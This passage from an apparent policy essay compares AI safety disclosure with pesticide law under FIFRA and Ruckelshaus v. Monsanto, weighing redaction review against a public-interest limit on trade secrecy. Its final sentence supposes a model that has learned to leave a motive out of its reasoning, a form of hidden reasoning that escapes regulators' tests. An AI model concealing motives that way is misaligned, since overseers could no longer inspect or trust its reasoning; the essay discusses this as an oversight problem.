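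Official review of redactions and a public-interest limit on trade secrecy each cover a weakness in the other. If officials review redactions under the present standard, they will often have to approve the removal of important safety facts, because those facts are trade secrets. If the law has a public-interest limit but nobody checks redactions, companies may keep redacting as they do now. Hattingh thinks the limit matters more, partly because it would warn companies early that the law might not always protect their secrets. There are precedents for such a limit. California exempts some health and safety data from trade secrecy, and a proposed federal law on AI liability would let companies seeking its legal protection redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

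### Pesticide tests and factory processes

American pesticide law shows how both kinds of division can work. Section 10 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act gives the public access to the aims, methods and results of tests on registered pesticides, along with data on their effects on people, wildlife and the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not disclose manufacturing or quality-control processes unless it first decides that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. That exception closely resembles the limit Hattingh proposes. The law also distinguishes between readers, since the EPA may not knowingly give a company's data to businesses that make or sell pesticides in other countries.

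The tests themselves were commercially valuable. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted, and a competitor that could rely on such data could register its own product without much of that expense. Congress partly dealt with this by making competitors pay for some uses of the data. A similar rule for AI could let rivals use a disclosed safety method for a fee, which would preserve some of the incentive to develop such methods. However, it would be hard to prove that a rival had used a training method.

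When Monsanto challenged the law in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the outcome depended on what the government had promised when it received each set of data. Before 1972 the government promised no secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably have counted on it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law protected information that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing it later could amount to taking property. From October 1978 companies knew what the EPA might disclose, and Monsanto still submitted data in return for the right to sell its products. The Court left the law in force and held that Monsanto would have to seek compensation from the government for any taking, contrary to Hattingh's claim that it struck down part of the law.

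A regulator that may want to publish details about training should therefore say so before it collects them. Hattingh adds that a state can reduce the legal risk by offering something in exchange for disclosure, such as registration or protection from liability. That is easier in an industry where companies need official approval to sell, as pesticide makers do.

Pesticide law can separate safety tests from manufacturing details because a pesticide's safety depends mostly on the finished chemical. A toxicologist can study its effects on rats without knowing how the factory made it, and precautions such as gloves and limits on spraying come after manufacture. Similarly, an AI developer can describe some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a system that monitors for misuse, without describing how it trained the model. But when a developer trains the model itself to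 refuse, admit failure or reason honestly, the safeguard is part of the training process. Explaining the safeguard then means explaining that process, and pesticide law would normally keep the equivalent manufacturing details secret.

In chemistry, too, the same fact can concern both a process and its safety. Manufacturers of the herbicide 2,4,5-T could contaminate it with dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, if they let the reaction get too hot. A laboratory could still measure the dioxin in the finished herbicide without learning how the factory controlled the temperature. Regulators can similarly test a finished model's refusals without learning how it was trained. But they have no equivalent test for a motive that a model has learned to leave out of its reasoning, so they have to ask about the training or rely on someone who has seen the records.
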